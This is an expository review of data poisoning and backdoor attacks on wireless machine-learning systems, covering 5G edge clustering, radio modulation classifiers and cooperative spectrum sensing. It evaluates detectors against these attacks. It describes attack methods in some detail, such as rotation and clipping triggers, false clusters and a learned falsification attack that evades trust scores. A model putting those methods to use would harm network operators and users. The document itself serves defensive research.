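| False cluster, with detector | about 38 | 10 s |

If 1,000 requests form eight clusters, an average cluster contains 125 requests, so poison made up about 11% of the total. Even if every poisoned request counted as badly served, the scattered attack must have caused at least 340 more real requests to be badly served, and the false cluster at least 412.

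### Scoring requests with a Gaussian mixture

Distance from a single centre would be a poor anomaly score here, because the clean requests have several centres. Salmi and Bogucka instead used a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as a sum of bell-shaped clusters:

$$p(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(x;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

Each term is a bell curve in three dimensions, where $\mu_k$ is its centre, $\Sigma_k$ sets its width and tilt, and $\pi_k$ is the share of requests that belong to it. Software usually fits the model much as it would run k-means, except that a request can belong partly to several curves. It estimates how much each request belongs to each curve, recalculates the curves from those estimates, and repeats.

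The detector fits the mixture to a trusted history of requests, which Salmi and Bogucka generated from all the services in the 5G standard, including ones that did not occur in the test. It then computes the log-likelihood of each new request, log *p*(*x*), and flags the request if this value is below a threshold. The published steps reverse the inequality, which would flag the most typical requests, but the explanation beside them makes clear that the suspicious requests are those far from a centre. The rule is equivalent to the usual one of flagging anomaly scores above a threshold, with −log *p*(*x*) as the score.

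The threshold is a log-likelihood of −14.52. To illustrate this with an invented example, suppose eight equally large clusters each have a standard deviation of 5 units in every direction, and only the nearest clusters matter.

| Where the request lies | Log-likelihood | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| At the centre of a cluster | −9.7 | No |
| Midway between centres 25 units apart | −12.1 | No |
| Midway between centres 40 units apart | −17.0 | Yes |

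The detector therefore catches poisoned data in wide gaps between clusters but misses it in narrow ones. This weakness matters because Salmi and Bogucka found that their attacks did the most harm where the boundary between clusters was unclear.

Against the scattered attack, the detector still reduced the number of badly served requests to nearly the level without an attack. It raised 31 false alarms, a rate of 3.1% if it checked 1,000 clean requests. The system also used more energy, because it now relied on four servers with more computing power.

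It is less clear how many poisoned requests the detector removed. The threshold corresponds to the 9th percentile of the log-likelihoods. If that means the lowest 9% of all 1,125 requests in the test, the detector flagged about 101, of which 31 were clean and about 70 were poisoned. The detection rate would then be about 56% and the precision about 69%. The percentile could also refer to the trusted history, but then we would expect about 90 false alarms among 1,000 similar clean requests, not 31. On either reading, precision was at most about 80%, since even a detector that caught all 125 poisoned requests would have raised 156 alarms, including the 31 false ones.

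Salmi and Bogucka chose the threshold with the highest precision because they wanted to lose as few legitimate requests as possible. An operator could not tune a threshold this way during a real attack, because they would not know which requests were poisoned. A threshold tuned on the attack it has to stop will also tend to look better than one set beforehand.

### Finding a whole false cluster

The same detector did badly against the false cluster. The trusted history covers every service in the standard, so when the false cluster lies near one of them, each poisoned request gets an ordinary score, even if nobody on the network currently uses that service. The only sign of poisoning, if there is one, is an extra cluster in the data.

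To count clusters, Salmi and Bogucka used the silhouette score. For a request *x*, let *a* be its average distance to the other requests in its own cluster, and *b* its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The score is

$$\text{sil}(x)=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A request with *a* = 6 and *b* = 30 scores 0.8. If k-means has to fit nine natural groups into eight clusters, two groups share a cluster, and *a* might rise to 20 for some requests, which lowers their score to 0.33. The system tries several values of *k* and keeps the one with the highest average score. It already does this in normal operation to choose the number of clusters, so getting the count takes little extra computation.

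If the best *k* is larger than the number of historical legitimate clusters, the detector looks for malicious clusters. It fits a Gaussian mixture to the centres of the historical clusters and uses it to score the centres of the current clusters rather than individual requests. If a centre is improbable under the mixture, the detector removes the entire cluster.

Counting fails when the false cluster overlaps a real one and the two look like a single group. To handle this, Salmi and Bogucka added quantile-quantile (Q-Q) plots, which compare a cluster's sorted values with the values a bell curve would produce at the same ranks. A bell-shaped cluster gives a straight line. If the line bends, the cluster may be two clusters, so the detector increases *k* and fits the mixture again. This still failed to separate clusters whose centres were very close together.

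The simulated data also seem to violate the Q-Q test's assumption that clean data are bell-shaped. The computing loads were spread evenly, and Salmi and Bogucka tried to make them bell-shaped with a power transform, which raises each value to some power. This can skew evenly spread values towards one end, but it cannot produce a central hump with thin tails on both sides. A clean cluster could therefore produce a bent Q-Q line for computing load.

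Removing clusters also makes false alarms more harmful, because wrongly flagging a centre discards a whole service's requests rather than just one. If an operator launched a service that the standard does not list, its requests could form an extra cluster in an unfamiliar place, which this detector would remove.

Samples that lie unusually close together can be a sign of poisoning. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) studies an attack on image classifiers in which the poisoned samples lie close to one another and near the average of the class they target. Two simple defences, one based on proximity to neighbours and the other on average distance, could identify the poisoned samples without error on handwritten digits and small photographs. Ordinary nearest-neighbour screening does the opposite and treats a sample with close neighbours as safe. The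 two defences might work less well on edge requests, since many legitimate sensors of the same model would also send nearly identical ones.

Another option is to check who sent the data. In *A probabilistic trust model and control algorithm to protect 6G networks*, Sánchez, Alcarria and Robles (2024) first use Gaussian mixtures and clustering to find anomalous devices, then examine those devices' traffic patterns and the content they send. In simulations, their system detected up to 92% of malicious data injections. This kind of check would suit the false cluster, because one impersonated device suddenly sends many similar requests.

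### Most of the poison probably stayed in

Against the false cluster, the extended detector raised 33 false alarms and missed 78 poisoned requests. Salmi and Bogucka describe this as good detection and recovery. The service figures support that description, since badly served requests fell from 551 to about 38, only 24 more than without an attack.

The detection rate looks much worse. If the attacker injected 125 requests and the detector missed 78, it caught 47, or 38%. It also flagged 33 clean requests, so its precision was 59%. Poison still made up 78 of the 1,045 remaining requests, or 7.5%, compared with 11% before the clean-up. These rates assume 125 poisoned requests, based on the statement that their number equalled the average cluster size. If that average also included the 1,000 extra requests that Salmi and Bogucka used to start the system, the attacker injected 250 and the detection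 rate was 69%. This reading is less natural because they left the extra requests out of the results.

The detector is meant to delete whole clusters, but it missed most of the false one. The false cluster may have overlapped a real one, so that the detector removed only the part outside the overlap. This is more likely than the detector removing the entire false cluster in some runs and none of it in others, with the figures averaged over all runs. In that case, it would have failed completely in about 62% of the runs, and each failure would have left more than 500 extra requests badly served, so the average would be over 300, not 24.

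That would also explain why the remaining poison did so little harm. The false cluster caused damage by getting its own centre, which rearranged the other centres. Once the detector had broken it up, the leftover requests would have joined a real cluster nearby and could only shift its centre. If 78 poisoned requests joined a cluster of 125 clean ones and lay 10 units from its centre on average, they would move the centre by just under 4 units on a scale of 100, and most requests would still go to the right server.

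Operators care about service, but the figure of 38 badly served requests shows only that the detector stopped this particular attack from rearranging the clusters. An attacker who wanted to shift one cluster by a few units, perhaps to send some mission-critical requests to a weaker server, might be satisfied with the 78 that got through. The total also weights every request equally, so a stuttering video call counts the same as a late collision warning.

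The service figures may also understate the harm from false alarms. In most of the systems discussed so far, deleting a clean sample removes a past record from the training data. Here, the sample is also a task that somebody is waiting for, and Salmi and Bogucka write that the 31 clean requests flagged during the scattered attack "were lost". If the 33 flagged during the false-cluster attack were lost too, and are not already counted among the 38 badly served requests, then 71 of the 1,000 real requests got poor service or none. That is still far fewer than 551, but it is five times the number without an attack. An operator could avoid much of this loss by serving suspicious requests as usual and excluding them only from the next clustering, though the fake ones would then continue to use up server time.

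### What the simulation leaves out

The simulation made detection easier. Salmi and Bogucka drew the delays and error rates from bell curves and fitted a model made of bell curves. They also generated the trusted history in the same way as the requests under test, so normal traffic was the same in both. Real requests may be much less regular. Many devices might ask for exactly the same values while a few applications ask for unusual ones, and the mix would probably change during the day.

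The study also deliberately leaves out the radio channel, because the channel's distortions might have hidden the effects of the poisoning. This makes the attacks easier to study, but a working detector would have to cope with those distortions. It leaves realistic channels and a fuller network model to later work.

Even within the simulation, an operator would have to know which attack to expect. The detector for individual requests had trouble with the false cluster, and the detector for whole clusters has no obvious way of catching scattered points. Running both takes little computation once the models are fitted, since each decision requires a single comparison. But if the two detectors flagged different clean requests at the rates in these experiments, about 6% of legitimate requests would be flagged.

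### From removing requests to hardening the classifier

Salmi and Bogucka moved away from anomaly detection in their later work on the problem. In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks in Fog Computing Resource Provisioning Through Proactive Hardening* (2026), they call it a reactive defence that does not work in real time and relies on computationally complex statistics. They had earlier judged it less harshly, stressing that the models could be fitted offline and that each check was quick.

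The new simulation again uses k-means, now with five requirements per task, to assign tasks to virtual machines (software-defined shares of a server). The attacker sends test requests to find the boundaries between clusters, then slightly alters real requests so that demanding tasks fall into clusters meant for weaker machines. The title calls this evasion, but the altered requests also become poisoned training data once the system keeps them for its next clustering. Each change has a strict size limit, so a request moves only a short way across a boundary and would probably score as nearly normal under a Gaussian mixture.

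The new defence is adversarial training. The defender takes ordinary requests, searches for small changes that would push them into the wrong cluster, and trains the classifier to give the changed requests the same answer as the originals. This doesn't require flagging or deleting anything, so there are no false alarms. The attack raised the share of tasks that finished late or with too many errors from 6% to 38%, and adversarial training brought it back to 6%.

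This result does not show that hardening is better than detection, because Salmi and Bogucka did not run the Gaussian mixture detector against the new attack or test the hardened classifier against scattered points or a false cluster. Training a classifier to ignore small changes to real requests would not obviously help against a false cluster, where the attacker invents the requests.

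## Can detectors find hidden triggers in radio signal data?

A backdoor in a radio classifier does no visible harm until the attacker sends the trigger, so nothing prompts the operator to look for it. The operator of a poisoned edge system, by contrast, would notice that many requests were badly served. Researchers have mostly studied backdoor detection on modulation classifiers. Detectors did well when many recordings were poisoned or when they were given labels identifying the poisoned recordings. They caught little of the poisoned data in two recent attacks. Hardly any of the radio studies report how many clean recordings a detector flags.

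### What a modulation classifier learns

A transmitter sends bits by changing a radio wave's amplitude and phase, and its modulation scheme is the set of changes it uses. BPSK switches between two phases and 8PSK between eight, both at constant amplitude. QAM16 uses sixteen combinations of phase and amplitude. A modulation classifier identifies the scheme from the received signal alone, for example to check that a transmitter is using the one permitted waveform.

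In *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu used a public dataset of eleven modulation schemes, with 1,000 recordings of each scheme at each of 20 noise levels. Each recording is one training sample and consists of 128 I/Q samples, or 256 numbers. Their neural network reduces these numbers in stages to 64 activations, which are the outputs of the 64 neurons in its last hidden layer. The final layer turns the activations into a probability for each scheme.

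They tested the attack on only two of the schemes. They rotated some QAM16 recordings by a fixed angle, labelled them 8PSK and trained the network on the mixture. The network can fit all of this data at once by learning to answer "QAM16" unless the signal has that particular rotation. Two separate numbers describe the result:

$$\text{clean accuracy}=P\big(f(x)=y\big),\qquad \text{attack success}=P\big(f(T(x))=t\mid y\neq t\big)$$

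Here *f* is the trained network, *y* is the true scheme, *T* adds the trigger and *t* is the scheme the attacker wants the network to output. An ordinary test set contains no triggers, so it measures only clean accuracy. With 100 poisoned recordings, which Davaslioglu and Sagduyu count as 10% of the data, attack success exceeded 90% at every noise level. Even with 400, clean accuracy stayed very close to that of a network trained on clean data.

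The same gap appears with much simpler models. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) planted backdoors in several standard small-image classifiers, and the attacks succeeded 97% to 100% of the time. On handwritten digits, clean accuracy changed by at most 1.15 percentage points, which an operator could easily attribute to chance.

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu first tried to obscure the trigger, without detecting poisoned samples, by rotating the training recordings at random. Clean accuracy at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels fell from 80% to 52%, and to 37% when the receiver also rotated incoming signals. Random rotation is common in training image classifiers, but it changes a signal's phase, which carries much of the information in a modulated signal. If these figures refer to the two-scheme test, 52% is close to chance. The paper doesn't report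 attack success on the rotated data, so it doesn't show whether the defence would have stopped the backdoor.

### Checking the signal itself

A detector could screen the raw recordings for unusual ones, as in the traffic examples, but radio triggers are often too faint for this. *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting* (2025) used real Wi-Fi and LoRa transmissions and networks that identify a transmitter by small quirks of its hardware. The attacker tampers with a ready-made model instead of the operator's dataset, but the trigger still has to pass undetected when recordings are screened. The trigger was a short burst of noise, and the signal was roughly 150 to 200 times as powerful.

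The screen was an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and flags items that end up alone after only a few splits. Across five datasets, adding the trigger changed the share of flagged recordings by between −4.7 and +6.4 percentage points, with the share falling on two of them.

Raw signals can still expose a false label. Huang, Liu and Wang (2023), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Modulation Classifiers*, point out that certain classical statistics of a signal do not change when it rotates. A simple example is

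$$\kappa=\frac{E\lvert y\rvert^4}{\left(E\lvert y\rvert^2\right)^2}$$

where *y* is a received I/Q value. In an idealised signal without noise, κ is 1 for 8PSK, because every point has the same amplitude, and 1.32 for QAM16. Rotation does not affect amplitude, so a rotated QAM16 recording labelled 8PSK still gives 1.32 and stands out among the real 8PSK recordings.

Noise makes the check less useful. The two figures become 1.17 and 1.44 at 10 decibels. At 0 decibels they become 1.75 and 1.83, which are too close to tell apart reliably from a recording of 128 values. Huang and colleagues call this kind of check particularly effective against rotation triggers, but they rely on older work for that claim and give no detection rate of their own.

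They also designed an attack that avoids it. The attacker starts with a genuine BPSK recording and changes each value by at most 0.0001, so that the network's features for the recording resemble those of an 8PSK signal with the trigger. The recording is still BPSK and its label is correct, so the tampering doesn't show in the label or the classical statistics and leaves a difference only inside the network.

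Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, explain why clean and poisoned inputs with the same label should produce different activations: the network uses different features to reach that label. In Davaslioglu and Sagduyu's experiment, it labels a clean recording "8PSK" because of features typical of 8PSK, but gives a poisoned recording that label because of features typical of QAM16 together with the rotation. To use this difference, the defender must first train a network on the suspect data, then remove the suspicious recordings and train again. The defender must also have the recordings, which a server does not if the backdoor arrives in a client's model update.

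### The median test

The median absolute deviation (MAD) test measures how far a value lies from the median, relative to the usual spread. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu borrowed it from Neural Cleanse, a defence for image classifiers, and applied it to the activations of the last hidden layer. For values $X_1,\dots,X_n$ with median $\hat X$,

$$\text{MAD}=\operatorname{median}_i\lvert X_i-\hat X\rvert,\qquad s(X_i)=\frac{\lvert X_i-\hat X\rvert}{1.4826\cdot\text{MAD}}$$

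and the test flags anything with a score above 2. The constant comes from the bell curve. Half of all values in a bell curve lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, so the MAD is 0.6745 standard deviations, and multiplying it by 1/0.6745 = 1.4826 gives the standard deviation.

For the values 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 24 and 24, the median is 13. The distances from it are 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 11 and 11, and their median is 2. Both 24s score 11/(1.4826 × 2) = 3.7, so the test flags them. A test based on the ordinary mean and standard deviation would miss both, because the two 24s raise the mean to 15.4 and the standard deviation to 5.6, leaving them only about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

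Davaslioglu and Sagduyu mistakenly write that a point with a score above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. The cut-off sets the false-alarm rate, which is about 4.6% if clean values follow a bell curve. The chance that a flagged recording is poisoned depends on the share of recordings that are poisoned. Their percentages imply about 800 clean training recordings per scheme, of which the test would flag about 36 by chance. Even if it also caught all of 48 poisoned recordings, its precision would be only 57%.

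Davaslioglu and Sagduyu ran the test at 10 decibels with 48 and with 480 poisoned recordings. With 480, the poisoned recordings scored visibly higher than the clean ones. With 48, the scores of the two groups did not differ significantly, and the test fell far short of catching all the poisoned recordings.

One would expect the opposite from an outlier test, since outliers are easiest to recognise when they are rare. This is probably because the network learns the trigger only weakly from 48 examples and processes those recordings much like any others. Attack success also rose with the number of poisoned recordings, but about 100 were enough for 90% success, and the experiment doesn't show whether the median test works with that many.

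### Clustering the activations

Activation clustering looks for a group of poisoned samples instead of scoring each one separately. Chen and colleagues developed it for images and text:

1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training sample through the trained network and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the samples by class.
4. Compress the activations to a few dimensions, because distances mean less when there are many.
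5. Within each class, use k-means to split the samples into two clusters.
6. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

Step 6 is necessary because k-means produces two clusters whether or not anyone has poisoned the class. One of the three checks Chen and colleagues suggest is to compare the clusters' sizes. Clean classes split into roughly equal halves in their experiments, so a much smaller cluster is suspicious. Another is to compute the silhouette score, which is high when the two clusters are compact and far apart. A high score is suspicious, and they suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 if there is no trusted data to set it with.

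The third way is to train a new network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the samples in that cluster. It would identify rotated QAM16 recordings as QAM16 and so expose their false labels. This requires another training run, and it would probably miss the poison designed by Huang and colleagues, because those recordings are correctly labelled as BPSK.

#### The 98% result

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu used a different version on radio signals. They compressed the activations with t-SNE, which maps the recordings in two or three dimensions and places those with similar activations close together. With 80 poisoned recordings, far fewer than the 480 the median test could handle, the clean and poisoned recordings formed well-separated groups on the map. A support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two groups, told them apart with more than 98% accuracy.

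But they fitted that classifier to recordings already labelled as clean or poisoned. They also tried a range of settings for the map and tuned the classifier, which an operator could not do without those labels. The result shows that the activations contain enough information to separate the two groups, but not that a detector without labels would find the boundary or recognise which side was poisoned.

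Accuracy can also overstate how well the detector finds poisoned recordings. If there were ten clean recordings for every poisoned one, a detector with 98% accuracy might miss 22% of the poisoned recordings. The paper does not give separate detection and false-alarm rates.

#### A test without the answers

Huang and colleagues tested clustering in conditions closer to an operator's, without using any information about which recordings were poisoned. They ran their own hidden attack on the same kind of radio data, compressed the activations and split them with k-means. At 18 decibels, the recordings labelled 8PSK formed one group and those labelled BPSK formed two, one of which was the poisoned recordings. Over 20 repetitions, detection became more likely as the trigger got longer. They call detection reliable at the trigger lengths the attack needs, usually more than 25 of the 128 I/Q values.

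However, the poison made up 100 of the 250 recordings labelled BPSK, or 40%, and a group that large is easy to find. Huang and colleagues also do not explain how the detector decides that a class has two groups when k-means always returns two. They count the detector as successful if it recognises that the dataset is poisoned, so the result does not show what share of the poisoned recordings a filter would remove, or how many clean ones it would remove with them.

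### Two recent attacks

Salmi and Bogucka's amplifier attack uses extra clipping as its trigger. In their simulation at 8 decibels, it succeeded as often with 5% of the symbols poisoned as the rotation attack did with 12%. The backdoored network's accuracy on clean data stayed within about 2% of the original network's. Salmi and Bogucka tested three defences, and all three failed.

The first was Neural Cleanse. For each scheme, it searches for the smallest change that makes the network classify signals as that scheme, then uses the median test to check whether any scheme needs an unusually small change. Salmi and Bogucka report scores between 0.92 and 1.13 for all eleven schemes, well below the cut-off of 2. These cannot be ordinary median-test scores, because the median of eleven values is one of those values and would score zero. Salmi and Bogucka may have used another version of the index,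 but then the usual cut-off need not apply.

They say the failure occurs because adding a pattern to the signal cannot imitate clipping. But their attacker activates the backdoor by adding a pattern, an estimate of the distortion transmitted on top of a legitimate signal. A better explanation might be that the attacker switches at random among many such patterns, so there is no single small one to find.

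STRIP, the second defence, disturbs a signal in many ways and checks whether the network's prediction stays the same. A strong trigger should keep producing the attacker's chosen prediction, so entropy (the variety in the predictions) should be low. But the average entropy was 1.83 for clean signals and 1.81 for triggered ones, and detection confidence was below 54%. In the study on Wi-Fi and LoRa transmissions, STRIP's entropy also barely changed in most cases.

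Activation clustering gave a silhouette score of about 0.07, while Salmi and Bogucka expected at least 0.4 for a successful detection. They attribute the low score to the amplifier, which spreads the distortion across the whole signal so that it resembles natural clipping. That may be right, but their test also seems to differ from the original method. They used test signals and don't mention sorting them by class before clustering. If they clustered signals from all eleven schemes together, two clusters would probably fit badly with or without a trigger. A fairer test would cluster only training recordings with the target label and check whether the poisoned ones form a group.

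Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats*, compare three triggers at the same poisoning ratio of about 4%. They place their own trigger in the stretch of signal that contributes most to the network's answer, as estimated by an explanation method. Of the two triggers from earlier work, one adds weak noise at random positions, and the other adds the same pair of I and Q patterns to every signal. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against one type of network and how the defences performed.

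| Trigger | Attack success at −16 dB | Attack success at 16 dB | Detected by activation clustering | STRIP confidence | Neural Cleanse score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise at random positions | 22.7% | 73.6% | 29.3% | 60% | 1.1 |
| Same I and Q patterns | 41.4% | 80.5% | 72.2% | 95% | 2.6 |
| Most influential stretch | 68.7% | 80.3% | 8.15% | 54% | 0.92–1.13 |

The second and third triggers were equally successful in a clear signal, but clustering detected one about nine times as often as the other. A backdoor can therefore be effective without leaving an obvious group in the activations. The difference may arise because Salmi and Bogucka derive their trigger from typical signals of the target scheme, which probably moves the activations towards those of clean recordings with the same label.

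None of these percentages comes with a false-alarm rate. A detector that flagged half of the recordings at random would detect 50% of the poisoned ones, so 72.2% could be good or mediocre, but 8.15% is poor whatever the false-alarm rate.

Salmi and Bogucka's two papers also report identical Neural Cleanse scores and practically identical STRIP results for their own attacks, although the triggers and simulated signals differ. It is hard to see how two separate experiments would agree so closely, so it is safer not to count the papers as independent confirmations that these defences fail.

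### Where to put the threshold

The differing silhouette thresholds show how hard it would be to use clustering on an unfamiliar dataset. Chen and colleagues suggest 0.10 to 0.15, and Salmi and Bogucka expect 0.4. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) ran activation clustering on an image classifier with 0.4% of its training data poisoned, and all ten classes, including the poisoned one, scored between 0.31 and 0.34. A defender would suspect every class with the lower threshold and none with the higher one.

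*Detecting Backdoor Attacks via Similarity in Semantic Communication Systems* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest view of false alarms, though it covers a related problem, in which a system sends compressed features of a picture over a radio link instead of the picture itself. The poisoned samples were pictures of handwritten fours with a watermark and the label "1". The detector compares each picture's features with the average for 10,000 trusted pictures, using a distance that allows for how much each feature normally varies.

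With 5% of the data poisoned, a threshold at twice the average clean distance caught all the poisoned pictures, and overall accuracy was 96.46%. The errors were therefore all false alarms. About 3.7% of clean pictures were flagged, and they made up just over 40% of all flagged pictures. A higher threshold, set at the largest distance seen among clean pictures, produced almost no false alarms but caught only 79.54% of the poisoned pictures. Wei and colleagues had a large trusted set, a feature extractor trained on clean data and very regular pictures, so detection would probably be less accurate for a modulation classifier.

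Another well-known method, spectral signatures, does not need a decision about clusters. Tran, Li and Madry introduced it for images in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). Within each class, it finds the direction *v* in which the activations vary most and scores each sample by how far it lies from the class average $\bar a$ along that direction:

$$s(x)=\big((a(x)-\bar a)\cdot v\big)^2$$

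The defender then removes a fixed share of the samples, often the top 15%. In the original experiments, this removed many, and often all, of the poisoned images. None of the radio studies above tested this method, and results elsewhere suggest caution.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes the image attack on which Huang and colleagues based their radio version. In its tests, spectral signatures flagged 135 images from a set of 800 that included 100 poisoned ones. In most tests, none of the flagged images were poisoned, whereas flagging 135 at random would have caught about 17 poisoned images.

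The best settings for the spectral signature method also depend on how much of the data is poisoned, which the defender does not know. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tested models of program code and found that the usual settings were not the best in more than two-thirds of attack scenarios. Looking along more than ten directions helped when there was little poison, while three or fewer worked better when there was a lot.

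### Noise and the channel

Much less is known about how noise affects detection than about how it affects the attacks. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu report the median test at a single noise level, and Salmi and Bogucka break down attack success by noise level but not detection results. Huang and colleagues varied the noise and found it made little difference to clustering, but they generated the triggers independently of the noise and assumed that the channel does not alter them. A real trigger would fade and rotate with the rest of the received signal, which could scatter the poisoned recordings and make them harder to recognise as a group.

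Noise could also cause false alarms. An operator's dataset will contain strong and weak signals of the same scheme, and a network may well produce quite different activations for a clear 8PSK recording and a noisy one. K-means could then split a clean class into clear and noisy halves, with a respectable silhouette score. If the weak signals are the minority, the rule based on cluster size would flag them as poisoned, and removing them would leave the classifier with fewer examples to learn from of the signals that are hardest to recognise. Running the detector separately at each noise level would avoid some of this, but each group would contain fewer poisoned recordings, and both the median test and clustering worked most clearly when there were many.

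In some attacks, the trigger is a condition of the channel. *A Channel-Triggered Backdoor Attack on Wireless Semantic Image Reconstruction* (2025) describes a receiver that reconstructs pictures correctly except under one particular channel condition, when it produces a picture of the attacker's choice. The transmitted picture is clean even when the backdoor is activated. The attacker controls the whole training process, so the victim receives a finished model and has no training set to screen.

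## Can false spectrum reports and network measurements be caught as they arrive?

Most of the detectors described so far work on stored data, which an operator has time to examine before training. But a network may act on other radio data within a second, to decide who may transmit or which base station should serve a phone, and only later train a model on it. A detector for such data has to be fast, but removing a false record can improve both the live decision and the training data. Researchers have tested detectors on reports from devices that check whether a radio channel is free, and on measurements that Open RAN base stations send to their controller. These tests measured detection and speed, but largely did not examine the benefit for later training.

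### Many sensors, one decision

Much of the radio spectrum belongs to licence holders, such as television broadcasters, who don't use every channel in every place. In cooperative spectrum sensing, unlicensed devices work together to find unused channels. A single device can easily miss a licensed transmitter if a building blocks the signal or fading weakens it, so several devices measure the channel and send their results to a fusion centre, which decides whether the channel is free and tells them all.

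The usual measurement is the average power at the antenna over *T* samples of the received signal *v*:

$$x=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lvert v[t]\rvert^2$$

Noise alone gives a low value, and a licensed signal raises it. A device can report *x* itself or only its decision, "occupied" or "free". The fusion centre may then take a majority vote or run a classifier trained on past reports labelled with the right answer.

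A malicious device can send false reports, an attack called spectrum sensing data falsification or a Byzantine attack. *Development of a Model for Detecting Spectrum Sensing Data Falsification Attack* (2025) lists three simple versions, in which the device always reports "occupied", always reports "free", or always reports the opposite of what it measured. False "occupied" reports waste the channel or keep it clear for a greedy attacker. False "free" reports cause devices to transmit while the licence holder is using the channel.

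*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) adds that broken devices also send wrong reports. Those reports count as clean because no attacker has touched them, but the fusion centre loses little by ignoring them. Some false alarms are therefore harmless or even useful in this setting, which is rarely true when a filter deletes unusual traffic records.

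### Comparing a device with its neighbours or its record

The fusion centre can check the devices against one another because they all listen for the same transmitter. *When Attackers Meet AI* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) describes the defences as essentially anomaly detection and sorts them into three families, based on statistics, machine learning and trust scores. Many defences in the first two families compare a device with its neighbours. One of them flags a device if its reporting history is unusually different from all the others or unusually similar to another device's, since colluding devices may send nearly identical numbers.

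Trust scores rely on a device's own record. A common version counts how often the device has agreed with the fusion centre's final decision (*r*) and how often it has disagreed (*s*):

$$R=\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

A new device starts with a score of 0.5. Its score would be 0.89 after 90 agreements and 10 disagreements, or 0.30 after 30 agreements and 70 disagreements. The fusion centre can exclude devices with low scores or give their reports less weight.

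Readings from honest devices vary a good deal, which makes both comparisons harder. Luo and colleagues examined a public dataset in which the strength of one television channel ranged from −45 to −100 dBm across 5,282 places in Atlanta, a difference in power of more than 300,000 times. An honest sensor in a basement may therefore report very different signal strengths from one on a roof. Comparing each sensor with its own past readings removes the effect of location, but the readings also drift. Luo and colleagues recorded 22 channels for 100 hours and found that the distribution of signal strengths changed from one 20-hour period to the next. They list weather, buildings and interference among the likely causes.

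### An attacker who learns when to lie

Luo and colleagues used this natural variation to design an attack that hides in it. The attacker controls a few sensors and sees only their readings and the decisions that the fusion centre announces. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker trains six small models to predict the centre's decision from the controlled sensors' readings alone.
2. If the best model has predicted at least 85% of past decisions correctly, the attacker goes ahead. Otherwise the sensors report honestly.
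3. The attacker finds the smallest change to the readings that would reverse the model's prediction, and reports the changed values.

The second step keeps the attacker from telling lies that probably won't work, and the third keeps each lie small. After every round, the attacker retrains the models on the newest decision. Most of the models settled after about 500 rounds of 30 seconds each, or a little over four hours.

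For the test, Luo and colleagues placed 20 cheap television receivers in and around a university building and recorded real broadcasts. They trained eight existing detectors on the first five hours of data, then replayed the rest with false values in place of some sensors' readings, so the attack was not live. The abstract gives the attack's success rate as up to 82%, but the detailed results for eight malicious sensors range from 71% to 90%, exceeding the abstract's figure for some detectors.

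The attacker does not attempt a lie in every round, so the share of all rounds with a wrong decision is a better measure of the damage. That share ranged from 45% with the trust-score detector to 80% with the detector that compares distances between neighbours. Five malicious sensors disrupted 43% of rounds on average when placed outdoors but only 17% indoors, presumably because the outdoor sensors received a clearer signal and the centre's classifier relied on them more.

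Trust scores are vulnerable to this attack because they treat the centre's decision as the truth, so a malicious sensor can outscore an honest one. Suppose a malicious sensor reports honestly in 80 of 100 rounds and lies in 20, and 16 of the lies succeed. If it agrees with the centre in 90% of its honest rounds, it collects 72 + 16 = 88 agreements and a score of 0.87. An honest sensor that reads the channel correctly 90% of the time will usually disagree with the centre when a lie succeeds, so it collects only about 77 agreements and a score of 0.77.

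### Limiting each sensor's influence

Luo and colleagues concluded that the centre may not be able to tell which sensors are malicious, but can still stop any small group from deciding the outcome. Their defence estimates how often a group of sensors could reverse the decision by changing only its own reports. If this influence exceeds a limit, the centre reduces the group's weight. For a group of *m* out of *n* sensors, up to half of them, the limit is

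$$\delta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c_1(m-n/2)}}-c_2\sum_{j}d_j$$

where the sum runs over the sensors in the group. The first term grows with the size of the group and reaches one half when the group contains half the sensors. The second lowers the limit for sensors that have changed. For each sensor, $d_j$ is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of its training readings and that of its recent ones. If 30% of a sensor's old readings were below −90 dBm and 55% of the new ones are, the gap at that point is 0.25.

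One setting in the experiments has 20 sensors, with $c_1$ = 0.5 and $c_2$ = 0.05. Without the second term, the limit on the share of decisions that sensors may reverse is about 1% for a single sensor, about 5% for a group of four, and 27% for a group of eight. With the second term, the limit for the group of eight falls to 17% if all eight have a gap of 0.25. An honest sensor whose surroundings have changed gets the same penalty, but Luo and colleagues argue that its old training data have become less useful anyway. The sensor also loses only part of its weight, so a false alarm does less harm than it would if the centre discarded the sensor's reports.

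The table shows the share of rounds with a wrong decision. The last two columns give results for the same trust-score detector, first alone and then with the limit.

| Malicious sensors out of 20 | Range across eight detectors | Trust scores | Trust scores and influence limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 6–11% | 6% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 21–31% | 21% | 5.0% |
| 6 | 34–48% | 34% | 8.2% |
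| 8 | 45–80% | 45% | 9.5% |

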